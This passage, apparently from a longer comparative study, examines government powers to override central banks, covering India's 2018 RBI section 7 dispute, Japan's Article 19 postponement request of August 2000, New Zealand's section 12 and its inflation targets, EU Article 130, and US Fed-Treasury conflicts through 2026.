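In a footnote, Acharya passed on a suggestion from Michael Patra, an RBI executive director, that governments and central banks should have a dispute mechanism with a referee, like the World Trade Organization's. Two months earlier, the RBI's lawyer had told a court that section 7 already provided a mechanism. But section 7 has no referee, because the government, one of the two parties, makes the final decision.

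Five days after the lecture, newspapers reported the letters, and several said the government had invoked section 7. Central Banking's *Government steps in as RBI row escalates* reported a rumour that Patel had threatened to resign. According to The Weekend Leader's *Autonomy for RBI vital, public interest paramount* (2018), P. Chidambaram, a former finance minister then in opposition, pointed out that governments had not used the section in the crises of 1991, 1997, 2008 or 2013.

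The finance ministry responded the same day, calling the RBI's autonomy, within the framework of the RBI Act, an "essential and accepted governance requirement". The Act includes section 7, so the ministry conceded less than it seemed to. The ministry added that it never disclosed the subjects of its consultations with the RBI and announced only final decisions. Indivjal Dhasmana (2018) noted in *Did it or didn't it?* that the ministry had avoided saying whether the government had invoked section 7.

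Raghuram Rajan, a former governor, said on 6 November that he too had received "innumerable letters" from ministries asking him to relax rules. He was calm about such pressure, but Central Banking's *Rajan sees room for disagreement between RBI and government* also reports that he thought triggering section 7 would be a reason to be "very worried".

### Whether the government issued a direction

Over a month into the dispute, the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, told India Today that the government was using "all instruments of consultation" to "nudge the central bank", and that even section 7 included a consultation process. He then described the section as a power that he hoped "may never be used". These words were more careful than the headline of BloombergQuint's report on the interview, *Arun Jaitley Admits Invoking Section 7 Of RBI Act*, which suggests that he confessed to using the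 power.

His remarks make sense only if he was distinguishing consultation under section 7, which the government had begun, from a direction, which it had not issued.

Other evidence supports this reading. The ministry had said that it announced final decisions, and it never announced a direction. In November the RBI's board spent nine hours negotiating over several of the government's demands, which would have been unnecessary if the RBI had been ordered to grant them. On 14 December Shiv Pratap Shukla, a junior finance minister, answered a parliamentary question about the RBI's autonomy. He repeated the October statement and listed the board's decisions, but did not mention a direction.

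This is weaker evidence than it would be in Canada, because an Indian government could lawfully have kept a direction secret. But Patel and Garg, who were on opposite sides, have both since published books about their time in office, and each would have had good reason to reveal a secret direction. None appears to have come to light by 2026.

### What the government asked for and what it obtained

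The RBI's board met on 19 November. It agreed to review four policies in line with the government's suggestions, according to Deepa Kumar's *Indian government involvement in banking policy* (2018). The fullest list of the board's decisions is in *RBI's decision on economic capital*, from Shankar IAS Parliament, a site for civil-service exam candidates. The government's parliamentary reply confirms the decisions on reserves and small businesses.

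| What the government wanted | What the board decided on 19 November |
|---|---|
| Lighter limits on eleven weak state-owned banks | It passed the question to the RBI's Board for Financial Supervision |
| Lower capital requirements, so that banks could lend more | It kept the minimum at 9% of risk-weighted assets, but gave banks an extra year to build up an additional buffer |
| More credit for small businesses | It advised the RBI to consider letting banks restructure troubled loans of up to 250 million rupees per borrower, if this did not threaten financial stability |
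| A larger share of the RBI's reserves | It set up an expert committee, whose members and terms the government and the RBI would choose together |
| More cash for non-bank lenders | The listed decisions contain nothing on this |

The government had obtained one delay and several reviews, but not a lower capital minimum or an immediate transfer of reserves. On the evening of 19 November, the result looked like a compromise that both sides could accept.

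Three weeks later, on 10 December, Patel resigned, citing personal reasons in a statement on the RBI's website. The government replaced him with Shaktikanta Das, a former civil servant who had supported its withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016. Several decisions then favoured the government. According to headlines on Central Banking's *Urjit Patel* page, the RBI reversed its position on restructuring troubled loans, having previously told banks to stop "extend and pretend". It also paid the government an early dividend before the 2019 general election, larger than the previous year's interim payment.

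The committee on reserves reached a more moderate result. On 26 December, the Reserve Bank of India announced the committee's members, with Bimal Jalan, a former governor, as chairman and Rakesh Mohan, a former deputy governor, as vice-chairman. Garg was also a member. Mohan had published an article that October called "Protect the RBI's balance-sheet", which Acharya had quoted at length in his lecture. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Lok Sabha Starred Question No. 12* (2019), Jalan's task included suggesting an adequate level of provisions against risk.

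In August 2019 the RBI's board accepted the committee's report and approved a transfer of about 1.76 trillion rupees, the largest until then. Most of this was the year's ordinary surplus. Only about 526 billion, roughly a seventh of the 3.6 trillion that the government had reportedly wanted, came from provisions that were excessive under the committee's formula.

The power companies also got relief, but from the Supreme Court, which struck down the February circular in April 2019. The court held that the RBI could order banks to start insolvency proceedings only in specific cases, with the government's authorisation. In Allahabad, Bhosale had raised the same doubt about the RBI's power.

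Override powers can generally work as threats without being used, but it is hard to say how much of this the government owed to section 7. The letters came before the board meeting, but so did weeks of bad publicity for both sides, and the government also had its own officials and appointees on the board. The largest concessions came after Patel had left, and his successor may have agreed with the government about small-business loans without feeling threatened.

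### Patel, Acharya and Garg

Patel says the quarrel began with the February circular, which made banks use India's new bankruptcy law. The law had given lenders a way to take companies from owners who did not repay. In his book *Overdraft*, Asia Times reports, Patel writes that the government tried to dilute the law. On this account, the RBI was finishing a reform that the government had begun but was no longer willing to complete.

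In Garg's account, the government turned to section 7 because it had run out of patience with a difficult governor, a frustration Jaitley shared. *What Led to Urjit Patel's Resignation?*, an extract from Garg's book, starts with electoral bonds, a scheme that let people give money to political parties without being publicly named. He says that the RBI had agreed to the scheme's main features before Patel changed his mind. Telangana Today's *Under Urjit Patel, RBI had a habit of making complete about-turns* (2023) reports that Garg also accused the RBI of similar reversals over the payments regulator, and of acting alone when it ordered payment firms to keep their data in India.

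The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Patel explains the main policy disagreement and Garg explains why ministers stopped trusting the Governor to settle it informally. The court record supports Patel on the timing. It shows that the circular was already causing friction in the first half of 2018, and that the government first supported faster action on bad loans and then asked for more time. But Garg's complaints cannot be dismissed as loyalty to his old employers. The government moved him to the power ministry in July 2019, within days of the budget, and Business Standard's review of his book, *We Also Make Policy*, notes that people took this as a sign that he had fallen out of favour. He may still have wanted to justify his own part in the dispute.

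Acharya's lecture is useful as a source because he gave it before anyone knew how the quarrel would end, but it was also part of the quarrel. He thanked Patel in a footnote for suggesting the theme, so the Governor had at least encouraged his deputy to speak. This gives some support to Jaitley's complaint that the RBI was the first to make the argument public. *RBI versus the government*, an analysis by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, blames both institutions for attacking each other through the media over matters they could have settled in private.

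None of the three offers much support for the other side's strongest point. The government owned the banks that wanted lighter rules and would receive any reserves the RBI released, so it was not a neutral judge of the public interest. But elected ministers had a reasonable claim to be heard on whether the economy was short of credit. A central bank can also be too cautious about its reserves, and Jalan's committee found that the RBI held somewhat more than it needed.

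### Section 7 and interest rates

The reported demands did not include a cut in the RBI's main interest rate. Since 2016 that decision has belonged to a Monetary Policy Committee, which Parliament created under section 45ZB of the same Act. As Acharya describes it, three members come from the RBI, including the Governor, who has a casting vote, and the government appoints three from outside. The committee aims for inflation of 4%, and the RBI must explain itself in writing to the government if inflation stays more than two percentage points away from that target for three quarters in a row. Acharya gave the government "much credit" for this reform in the same lecture in which he warned it about other matters.

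Section 7 probably does not let ministers override the committee. Section 45Z gives the chapter of the Act that created the committee precedence over anything inconsistent elsewhere in the Act. A direction to hold the rate at 6% after the committee had voted for 6.5% would be inconsistent with that chapter, so the committee's decision should stand. No court appears to have tested this reading. If it is right, section 7 gives the government broad power over the RBI's other work but little or none over interest rates. Britain's 1946 power has had roughly the same scope since 1998. The government can still lawfully influence monetary policy through the inflation target, which it sets every five years in consultation with the RBI.

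The government can also choose the people who vote on interest rates. The Reserve Bank of India's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting December 3-5, 2018* (2018) record Patel's last meeting, held less than a week before he resigned, when the policy rate was 6.5%. In February 2019, at the first meeting under his successor, Das, the committee cut the rate to 6.25%. Das declined to answer a question about political influence. He had one of six votes, and inflation was at an 18-month low, which would have been a good reason to cut under any governor.

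## Japan and New Zealand: delaying a vote and replacing the objective

India's section 7 leaves the final decision to the government. Japan and New Zealand chose weaker powers that don't let ministers dictate an interest rate. Under Article 19 of the Bank of Japan Act, the government can ask the central bank to postpone a vote, and the bank can refuse. The bank refused the first such request, on 11 August 2000. Section 12 of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act 1989 let the government replace price stability with another objective for up to a year at a time. New Zealand's ministers found it easier to renegotiate the inflation target than to use this power.

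### What Article 19 allows

The Bank of Japan's nine-member Policy Board, made up of the Governor, two deputies and six other members, sets monetary policy. Under the *Bank of Japan Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1997), the finance minister and the minister for economic and fiscal policy, or officials they send, may attend and speak at the Board's monetary policy meetings but may not vote. They can also submit proposals or ask the Board to postpone a vote until its next monetary policy meeting. The Board must then vote on the request by its usual majority of the members present, with the chair breaking a tie.

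Ministers can request a postponement without showing that there is an emergency or even giving reasons. The Act can require so little because the Board decides whether to grant the request, whereas Germany's government could once defer a Bundesbank decision without the bank's consent. A postponement also lasts only until the next meeting. Article 19 does not stop the government from asking again, but a majority of the Board would have to agree each time.

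Two of the Act's requirements can conflict. Article 3 requires respect for the Bank's autonomy, while Article 4 requires the Bank to keep in close contact with the government so that their policies are "mutually compatible". Article 19 provides a procedure for when they are not.

### The dispute over zero interest rates

In February 1999, with Japan's economy very weak, the Bank began to push the overnight rate at which banks lend to each other towards zero. By March the rate was 0.02% to 0.03%. In *日本銀行の金融政策 (1998~2003年)*, a history of the Bank's policy in those years, Akio Kuroda (2017) writes that the Bank did this partly to deflect political pressure to buy more government bonds. In April the Governor, Masaru Hayami, promised to keep the rate at zero until concern about deflation, a general fall in prices, had gone. Investors who believed him had less reason to demand higher interest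 on longer loans.

By the spring of 2000 Hayami thought it was nearly time to raise the rate. The new Prime Minister, Yoshiro Mori, disagreed. In a debate between party leaders on 12 June, Mori called for zero rates to continue. Two days later Hayami told reporters that the zero rate was an emergency measure and should not go on. According to the Associated Press (2000), he also argued that forecasts of 2% growth were inconsistent with an interest rate of zero.

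The Board held off in July after Sogo, a large department store chain, collapsed. Yutaka Yamaguchi, a deputy governor, said in a speech on 4 August, published by the Bank for International Settlements, that concern about deflation would be over once the Board was confident that private demand was leading the recovery. On 9 August Mori said he hoped the Bank would "pay due attention" to the need for recovery. The Japan Times' *Finance chief may fight interest rate hike* (2000) reported the next day that the finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, might ask for a postponement, and quoted him as saying, "It all depends on developments."

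### The meeting of 11 August 2000

A history by the Cabinet Office's Economic and Social Research Institute gives the fullest account of the meeting, drawing on the Bank's published minutes. The Bank's staff told the Board that Sogo's failure had done little damage to financial markets. Profits were improving and companies were investing more, although consumer spending was still weak. Most members concluded that deflation would soon no longer be a concern.

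They attributed the weak consumer spending to the order in which companies use extra cash. Companies first repay debt and rebuild their reserves, then invest, then pay dividends, and raise wages last, so households would feel the recovery late. The Board had some evidence that households were starting to benefit. Unemployment had fallen for two months in a row by June, and summer bonuses had risen for the first time in four years, according to Web Japan.

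The Ministry of Finance's representative doubted that higher profits would reach households. Employment conditions were still severe and consumption was flat, and the ministry wanted to see whether the rise in investment would last. The Economic Planning Agency's representative worried more that even a small rate rise might look like the end of a policy that put growth first, and that nobody could measure the effect on confidence. The agency considered the rate rise premature.

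Some Board members were also cautious. One argument for waiting was that the economy still had a lot of unused capacity. A Taylor rule, the kind of equation Siklos used to judge James Coyne's policy in Canada, gave an appropriate interest rate slightly below zero or barely above it. On this view, the Board should wait until the rule gave a clearly positive rate.

Falling prices were a further difficulty for Hayami's side. Consumer prices fell by 0.3% in 1999 and by 0.7% in 2000. The Bank of Japan (2000) itself described them that month as "somewhat weak", attributing this to slightly cheaper services and the earlier rise of the yen, which had made imports cheaper.

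The chair then proposed raising the target for the overnight rate to 0.25%. The two government representatives invoked Article 19 and asked the Board to postpone the vote until its next meeting, on 14 September. The Board rejected the request by eight votes to one and approved the rise by seven to two, so at least one member who opposed the rise also opposed the delay.

### The reversal

The rate rise caused little trouble at first. The Nikkei index of Japanese shares was back at 17,000 in late August. In October oil prices rose, American shares fell, and the Nikkei dropped below 15,000. In November the Bank still described the economy as recovering gradually, but its December survey showed that business confidence among large manufacturers had stopped improving. In February 2001 the government revised its estimate for July to September 2000, the quarter of the Board's meeting, to show output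 shrinking at an annual rate of 2.4%.

The Bank reversed its policy in three steps.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 9 February 2001 | It kept the overnight target at 0.25%, but cut the official discount rate to 0.35% and announced new ways of supplying cash to banks |
| 28 February 2001 | It cut the overnight target to 0.15% and the discount rate to 0.25% |
| 19 March 2001 | It began quantitative easing, supplying enough money to keep about 5 trillion yen in commercial banks' accounts at the Bank, which took the overnight rate back to around zero |

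The government had kept up its pressure in the meantime. Central Banking's *Japan govt keeps heat on BOJ as economy struggles* (2001) reports that, two days before the February meeting, most members of a government economic council wanted "ample and flexible provision of funds".

### Whether the reversal vindicated the government

Ministers had the stronger economic case. The economist Takatoshi Ito writes that the rise "turned out to be a mistake", since a recession began only two months later. There were also reasons to oppose the rise at the time. With prices falling and the interest rate at zero, the Bank could easily correct for waiting too long by raising the rate later, but if it moved too early, it could cut by only a quarter of a point. An early rise would also end the Bank's promise about deflation while prices were still falling, so investors might give less weight to its next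 promise.

But the government asked the Board for a delay of nearly five weeks, not for a zero rate until the economy was safe. Share prices recovered in those weeks, and most of the bad news arrived afterwards. The Board was so sure of itself in August that it would probably have raised the rate in September. To keep the rate at zero until the December survey, the government would have needed several more postponements, each approved by a majority of the Board. The recession also had causes abroad that neither side had predicted at the meeting.

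The Economic and Social Research Institute judges the Bank less harshly than Ito does, although it belongs to the government side of the dispute. It finds that the Bank needed to explain the quick reversal. However, most of the Board regarded the zero rate as an untried emergency measure, and remembered that the Bank had been criticised for raising rates too late in the bubble of the 1980s. They were also the first members to serve under the new law, and probably felt a particular need to show their independence. If so, pressure from ministers may have made a rise more likely.

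The Board may have made a second mistake by taking so long to reverse the first. Fujiwara (2004), in a Japanese article on how the Board votes, argues that majority voting among members with conflicting views can prevent policy from changing, and that this may well have happened between August 2000 and February 2001. A right to request a delay doesn't solve that problem. In January 2001 ministers wanted a change, and a postponement would only have preserved the rate they disliked. Article 19 also lets them propose a cut, but the Board decides whether to make it.

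### What a formal request achieved

The request did not delay the rise, but it put the government's position and the Board's answer on the public record. In July, a few weeks after Mori's intervention, the Board had put off a rise that Hayami wanted. The published record gives Sogo's collapse as a reason, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Prime Minister's views also counted. In August, by contrast, the government had to make a specific request and the Board had to answer it in a separate vote. The Bank announces its decisions straight after each meeting, publishes a summary of the discussion about a month later and releases full minutes after ten years.

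When the economy shrank, voters could therefore see that the government had warned against the rate rise and that the Board had gone ahead without its support. If ministers had lobbied in private, each side could have given a different account of what happened. But the public record also showed that ministers had been heavily defeated, and they would have looked even worse if the recovery had continued.

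Japan's government can also ask for a short break in a meeting instead of a postponed vote. In December 2022, before the Board voted to let long-term interest rates rise further, the government's representatives asked for about half an hour to contact their ministries. Kihara reported for Reuters, in *Govt representatives called for adjournment of BOJ Dec meeting*, that the Governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, agreed as chair. The Board did not need to vote on the break, and the break did not change the Board's decision on rates.

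Appointments give ministers more influence than either kind of request. The cabinet chooses the Board's members for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. In March 2026 the lower house approved two academics for the Board. Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs 2 Reflationists as BOJ Policymakers* describes them as reflationists, economists who favour easy money to raise growth and prices.

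### New Zealand's section 12

New Zealand's Parliament repeatedly changed who could give orders to the central bank. James Graham and Christie Smith trace the changes in a 2012 article for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. The Bank opened in 1934 with considerable legal independence. From 1936 it had to carry out the government's monetary policy, and from 1939 the finance minister could give it written instructions. Parliament took over the power to direct the Bank in 1950, returned it to the minister in 1960 and took it back in 1964. These changes made little practical difference, because the Bank needed the minister's approval to use most of its tools. Inflation was above 10% for most of the period from 1974 to 1987.

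The 1989 Act gave the Bank control of its tools and a single objective, price stability. But under section 12, the Governor-General, acting on the finance minister's advice, could direct the Bank to pursue "any economic objective" other than price stability for a stated period of up to 12 months. The government could issue such orders "from time to time", so it could follow one with another. It had to table each order in Parliament and publish it in the New Zealand Gazette, the official journal.

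If a collapse in exports had doubled unemployment, for example, the government could have ordered the Bank to aim for the highest possible employment for the next 12 months. The old inflation target would have lapsed at once. The first target agreement, reproduced in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices*, required new targets within 30 days of such an order. The minister would have had to negotiate them with the Governor, and the Bank would then have set interest rates to meet them. For up to a month, investors would have known that price stability was no longer the aim, but not what the new targets would be.

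The Act also let ministers tell the Bank to buy or sell New Zealand dollars, for example to weaken the currency and help exporters. But a weaker currency makes imports more expensive. If the instruction conflicted with price stability, the Governor could refuse to carry it out until the government obtained an order under section 12. A minister therefore could not pursue a cheap dollar at the expense of price stability while claiming that price stability was still the goal.

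### The cheaper route through the inflation target

Graham and Smith recorded in March 2012 that no government had used section 12. The Act offered an easier way to change monetary policy. It left the numerical definition of price stability to the Policy Targets Agreement, a published contract between the minister and the Governor, which they could replace whenever they both agreed.

| Date of agreement | What changed |
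|---|---|
| March 1990 | The first agreement told the Bank to bring inflation down to between 0% and 2% by 1992 |
| 1996 | The target band became 0% to 3% |
| 1999 | The Bank also had to avoid "unnecessary instability" in output, interest rates and the exchange rate |
| September 2002 | The band became 1% to 3%, on average over the medium term |
| 2012 | The Bank had to focus on the midpoint of 2% |
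| March 2018 | The Bank had to explain how its decisions supported employment |

Graham and Smith note that the government of the day initiated both changes to the band. Together they moved its midpoint from 1% to 2%. Under the first band, inflation of 2.5% would have obliged the Reserve Bank of New Zealand to explain itself and probably to raise interest rates, but after 1996 2.5% was within the band. The 2012 change was less of a concession, because the Bank was already aiming for 2% and thought that making this explicit would steady expectations.

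The agreement needed the Governor's signature, whereas a British chancellor can change the target alone in the yearly remit letter. But Section 9 required the minister to agree on targets with a governor before appointing or reappointing them, so a candidate who rejected the minister's target would presumably not have got the job. Alan Bollard signed the agreement of 17 September 2002 as "Governor Designate" (Scoop, 2002), as did Adrian Orr on 26 March 2018 (New Zealand Gazette, 2018).

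An order under section 12 would have announced that the government was giving up on price stability, and wage-setters would have expected higher inflation, as Barro and Gordon describe. The order would also have expired within a year. The 1996 band lasted until 2002, and ministers could present it as a more sensible definition of price stability. Agreed targets still had to be consistent with the Act's objective, so a government would have needed the order only if it wanted to set price stability aside altogether.

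### The law since 2018

Governments that wanted to change the objective have gone to Parliament. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* (New Zealand Legislation, 2018) added maximum sustainable employment to the Bank's objective of price stability and created a committee to make monetary policy (New Zealand Government, 2020). The Act still recognised the Crown's right to determine economic policy. The March 2018 agreement had added employment to the Bank's instructions before the law changed.

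The reform also ended the system of agreements. Since April 2019, the minister has instead issued a remit to the committee, and the first one did not need the governor's signature. The government used this power in the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee) Order 2021* to issue a new remit, which described a well-functioning housing market as "a critical component" of a sustainable economy.

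The current statute, the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, keeps a power to replace the objective. Its definitions refer to an Order in Council (an order made on ministers' advice) under section 125. Under the matching definition in the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Bill*, an "economic objective" can be set out in the Act or set by such an order. Luke Yeaman, the Australian Treasury official who told senators in Canberra that New Zealand's executive had no override, was therefore right only in the sense that ministers cannot dictate the interest rate.

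Parliament changed the objective again in 2023. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023*, which became law on 19 December and took effect the next day, restored price stability over the medium term as the Bank's only economic objective. New Zealand's Parliament has a single chamber, so a government with a majority can pass such a law without the obstacle Australian governments face in the Senate. This gives ministers even less reason to use a temporary order.

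### Who has the last word, and what the public learns

| Question | Japan, Article 19 | New Zealand, section 12 of the 1989 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The government's wish to delay a vote | The government's wish for another objective |
| Who decides? | The Policy Board, by majority | The Governor-General, on the minister's advice |
| What does it cover? | The timing of one vote | The objective of monetary policy |
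| How long does it last? | Until the next monetary policy meeting | Up to 12 months for each order |
| Who must be told? | The public, through the record of the meeting | Parliament and the public, through the Gazette |
| Must the legislature approve? | No | No |

In Japan the central bank makes the final decision on both when to vote and what rate to set. A request that the Board can refuse is hardly an override by the definition used for the other countries. New Zealand's government had the final say over the objective of monetary policy, but it could not guarantee a particular interest rate. A bank told to maximise employment might still have kept rates high if it believed that a cut would cause inflation and lead to greater job losses later.

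The public can learn more about the argument from the Japanese procedure. Anyone can read what the ministries said in August 2000, what the Board's members replied and how many of them agreed. An order under section 12 would have made public both the new objective and the fact that ministers had chosen it. The target agreements were less informative, because both parties signed them and readers could not tell from the text who had asked for the change. The minister alone issues the remit that replaced them, so the Governor has less influence over the target, but it is clear who is responsible for it.

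## The United States and the euro area: no formal override of monetary policy

Neither the US president nor any government in the euro area can lawfully overrule the central bank on interest rates. The EU treaties forbid it, and countries that had override powers had to repeal them. American law provides no override, so presidents and Treasury secretaries have looked for other ways to get the rates they wanted. Salib and Skinner argue from the American record that a narrow, public override might protect the Federal Reserve (the Fed) better than having none.

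### Article 130 and its list of prohibitions

Under Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks may not "seek or take instructions" from EU institutions, governments or anyone else when they carry out their treaty tasks. Governments and EU institutions promise not to try to influence the banks' decision-makers. Because the ban covers seeking instructions as well as taking them, a governor who asked a finance minister how to vote would break the treaty even if the minister refused to answer. Article 7 of the central banks' joint statute, reproduced in *Protocols annexed to the Treaty establishing the European Community*, repeats the rule.

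A government might argue that asking for a short delay is not an instruction. The ECB's convergence reports, which assess whether EU countries outside the euro are ready to adopt it, rule this out. They read Article 130 as forbidding governments to:

- give the central bank instructions;
- approve, suspend, annul or defer its decisions;
- censor its decisions on legal grounds, which is a matter for independent courts;
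- vote in its decision-making bodies;
- require it to consult them before it decides.

Canada's directive, Australia's section 11 and Britain's section 19 would fail the first test. Japan's Article 19 might pass, because the Bank of Japan can refuse a postponement. Similarly, in the euro area, the president of the Council, where EU ministers meet, may attend the ECB's rate-setting meetings and submit a motion for discussion, but has no vote.

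An override power breaks these rules even if no government uses it. EU law already prevails over conflicting national law, so a minister who tried to use the power should lose in court. But the ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* (2026) says countries must still remove the provision. The ECB also looks beyond the wording of the law, and is "particularly concerned about any signs of pressure" on a central bank's decision-makers.

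The June 2026 review covered the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden, and none of them had fully compatible legislation, according to an ECB press release (2026). A country's legislation can fall short without letting ministers overrule the central bank, because the review also covers professional secrecy, the ban on central bank lending to governments, and even the spelling of the word "euro". The National Bank of Romania's *Legal convergence criteria* lists four kinds of independence that the review examines: functional, institutional, personal and financial. A power to override decisions infringes institutional independence, while a power to sack the governor at will would infringe personal independence.

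### What the Netherlands and Germany gave up

The Dutch Bank Act of 1948 let the finance minister give the central bank directions when he thought them necessary to coordinate its policy with the government's. The bank could appeal to the Crown, which in practice meant the cabinet. No minister ever used the power, and the Netherlands dropped it in a new Bank Act in 1998. The change made little difference to interest rates. The Dutch had tied the guilder closely to the German mark since the early 1980s, so their rates had to follow German ones whatever the minister wanted.

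The German government's power was much weaker. The Bundesbank Act of 1957 freed the central bank from government instructions, but ministers could attend its council, propose motions and require it to defer a decision for up to two weeks. The council could then go ahead, for example with a rate increase, even if the government still objected. Since the council normally met every fortnight, this usually meant the government could delay a decision only until the next meeting.

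The German government's power to defer a Bundesbank decision for two weeks mostly gave it a chance to argue, although two weeks can matter when investors are selling a currency. German governments do not appear to have used the power formally, and Germany repealed it in 1997. The EU treaties modelled the ECB largely on the Bundesbank but required more independence than the Bundesbank then had.

### Changing the ECB's mandate

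If governments decided that price stability was the wrong primary objective for the ECB, they would have to amend the EU treaties. The objective appears in several treaty provisions and in the ECB's statute, so changing it fully would require the unanimous agreement of the member states' governments, followed by ratification in all 27 countries, some of which might hold referendums. Only 21 of the 27 use the euro, so a country outside the euro area, such as Sweden or Denmark, could veto the change.

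The ECB can change its numerical inflation target much more easily, because the treaties do not define price stability and its Governing Council does. In 2021 the council replaced its aim of inflation "below, but close to, 2%" with a target of 2%. In Britain, the chancellor can change the target by letter, but the Bank of England cannot change it. Debelle and Fischer recommended that central banks choose their instruments but not their goals, so the ECB has more freedom over its target than they wanted.

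Ministers have one indirect way to influence monetary policy. After consulting the ECB, they could agree unanimously to fix the euro's exchange rate against another currency, such as the dollar. The ECB would then have to set interest rates to maintain that rate, much as the Dutch did. Ministers have never made such an agreement.

Positive Money, a group that campaigns for monetary reform, describes the framework as "armour" against political capture but says it often leads to democratic isolation. The ECB is officially accountable to the European Parliament, which adopts a resolution on the ECB's annual report each year, but the ECB may ignore the suggestions in it. *On the institutional independence of the European Central Bank* supports freedom from interference in monetary policy but opposes freedom from democratic control. The treaties make the two hard to separate. If the ECB misjudges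 inflation badly for several years, governments can wait for its leaders' terms to end or try to amend the treaties, but neither would help in an emergency.

### Section 10(6) of the Federal Reserve Act

A sentence in Section 10(6) of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 looks like a sweeping override. When a power of the Federal Reserve Board "appears to conflict" with the powers of the Treasury secretary, the Board must use its power "subject to the supervision and control of the Secretary". The Treasury borrows for the government and would usually like to borrow cheaply, so a bold secretary might claim that a rise in interest rates conflicts with the Treasury's powers over debt and order the Fed to reverse it.

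Salib and Skinner reject this reading and think the section covers only fiscal matters, such as public money and the Treasury's own operations. Their main evidence is how the sentence got into the Act. Senator Robert Owen added it because the new law gave the Fed and the Treasury overlapping jobs. The Comptroller of the Currency, for example, would supervise the issue of banknotes under the direction of both the Board and the Treasury secretary. If the two gave him different orders, section 10(6) determined which one he should obey. Owen also wanted the Treasury to remain free to choose where to deposit the government's cash. A draft would have required the Treasury to use the new Federal Reserve banks, and he changed it to make this optional.

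Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Soon after the Act passed, the Attorney General advised that, under the section itself, the Board had powers of its own wherever no such conflict existed. Congress removed the Treasury secretary from the Board in 1935, which would have made little sense if the secretary could control the Board's decisions anyway. A review presented to a Senate committee in 1956 found that the section had never had a significant effect and recommended repealing it.

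However, section 10(6) does not specify who decides whether a conflict exists, and monetary and fiscal policy overlap more than they did in 1913. When the Fed buys mortgage-backed bonds, it lowers the cost of credit for one part of the economy, which some people regard as fiscal policy. It has also supplied dollars to the Treasury in exchange for foreign currency, an arrangement close to a loan. Salib and Skinner concede that a Treasury secretary might try to use the section in such cases. But the section would be a poor basis for dictating interest rates. The Treasury did not rely on it even in 1951, when the department most wanted to control rates.

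Congress has given the Treasury one clear veto since then. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed needs the Treasury secretary's approval before it sets up an emergency lending programme for firms that are not banks. The veto covers rescues in a financial crisis and leaves interest rates to the Fed.

### From wartime borrowing to the 1951 Accord

The Treasury controlled American interest rates for long periods without legal power to do so. During the First World War, the Fed agreed to lend cheaply to banks that bought war bonds. The preferential rates continued for a year after the armistice, while prices rose. In 1919 Benjamin Strong, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told the Treasury secretary, Carter Glass, that he would raise his bank's rate. Glass threatened to ask the President to remove him. The Justice Department then confirmed that the Fed had the right to set such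 rates.

During the Second World War, the Fed promised to keep interest rates on government bonds low, capping long-term rates at about 2.5%. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so the Fed had to buy whatever bonds investors wanted to sell at the agreed price. It paid for them with newly created money. The policy let the government borrow cheaply, but it prevented the Fed from limiting the growth of the money supply when inflation rose.

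The arrangement lasted more than five years after the war. President Harry Truman thought he had a duty to protect people who had bought war bonds, which would lose value if interest rates rose. His Treasury secretary, John Snyder, regarded the Fed as the Treasury's agent. When the Korean War brought new inflation in 1950, the Fed raised its rate. Snyder, who believed there was a clear understanding that it would not, later called the news "a body blow".

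Neither side had a procedure for settling the dispute, so they argued in public. In January 1951 Snyder suggested in a speech that the Fed would continue to hold rates down. Truman summoned the Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed's rate-setting body, to the White House on 31 January. His staff then told the press that the committee had agreed to keep supporting bond prices. The committee denied this and told Truman in a public letter that both sides had been "drawn into a false position".

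The Treasury and the Fed announced a settlement on 4 March. In their statement, known as the Accord, they said only that they had reached "full accord" on managing the debt and on monetary policy, to ensure that the government could borrow while creating as little money as possible to finance it. The Fed agreed to support the price of five-year notes for a little longer and then let the market set it. The Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, soon resigned, though Truman had effectively fired him.

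In the dispute that led to the Accord, as in the Coyne affair, the government could not lawfully give the central bank an order and could not accept its decision, so it put pressure on the people in charge. Canada's Parliament later wrote a procedure for such disputes into law. The Accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, and no court can enforce it, yet Americans treat it as the foundation of the Fed's independence.

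### Presidents after the Accord

Salib and Skinner suggest that the Accord shifted the pressure from the Treasury to the White House. Lyndon Johnson asked in 1965 whether he could fire the chairman, William McChesney Martin. The law lets a president remove Board members only "for cause", a term it does not define. Johnson's Attorney General advised that a disagreement over policy did not qualify as cause. After the Fed raised rates that December, Johnson summoned Martin to his Texas ranch and, according to some accounts, pushed him against a wall. Martin replied that the law gave the decision to the Fed, and the increase stood.

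Richard Nixon had more success pressuring Arthur Burns. His staff leaked to the press that he might enlarge the Fed's membership or give the White House more legal control over monetary policy. In a recorded conversation in December 1971, Burns told Nixon that the Fed had cut its discount rate to 4.5%, and Nixon encouraged him to keep pushing his colleagues. Nixon was seeking re-election the next year, and voters did not know about the conversation. Severe inflation followed, although rising oil prices also contributed to it.

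The pressure in 2025 and 2026 was much more public. In August 2025 President Trump, who had been demanding lower rates for months, announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a member of the Board, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications. She denied wrongdoing, and the courts let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. In January 2026 the chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with a criminal indictment over his testimony about building renovations. Powell said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates to suit the President.

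Trump clearly wanted lower interest rates, but he had no legal way to order them. The official disputes were therefore about mortgage forms and building costs, and a court could decide both without considering whether rates were too high.

### The case for giving the US Treasury an override

Salib and Skinner propose that Congress consider giving the Treasury the power to direct the Fed in wars, financial crises and other extreme circumstances, subject to conditions and legislative oversight. The Fed would have less legal independence, but they think it might have more independence in practice. Some of the claims behind this argument are much better supported than others.

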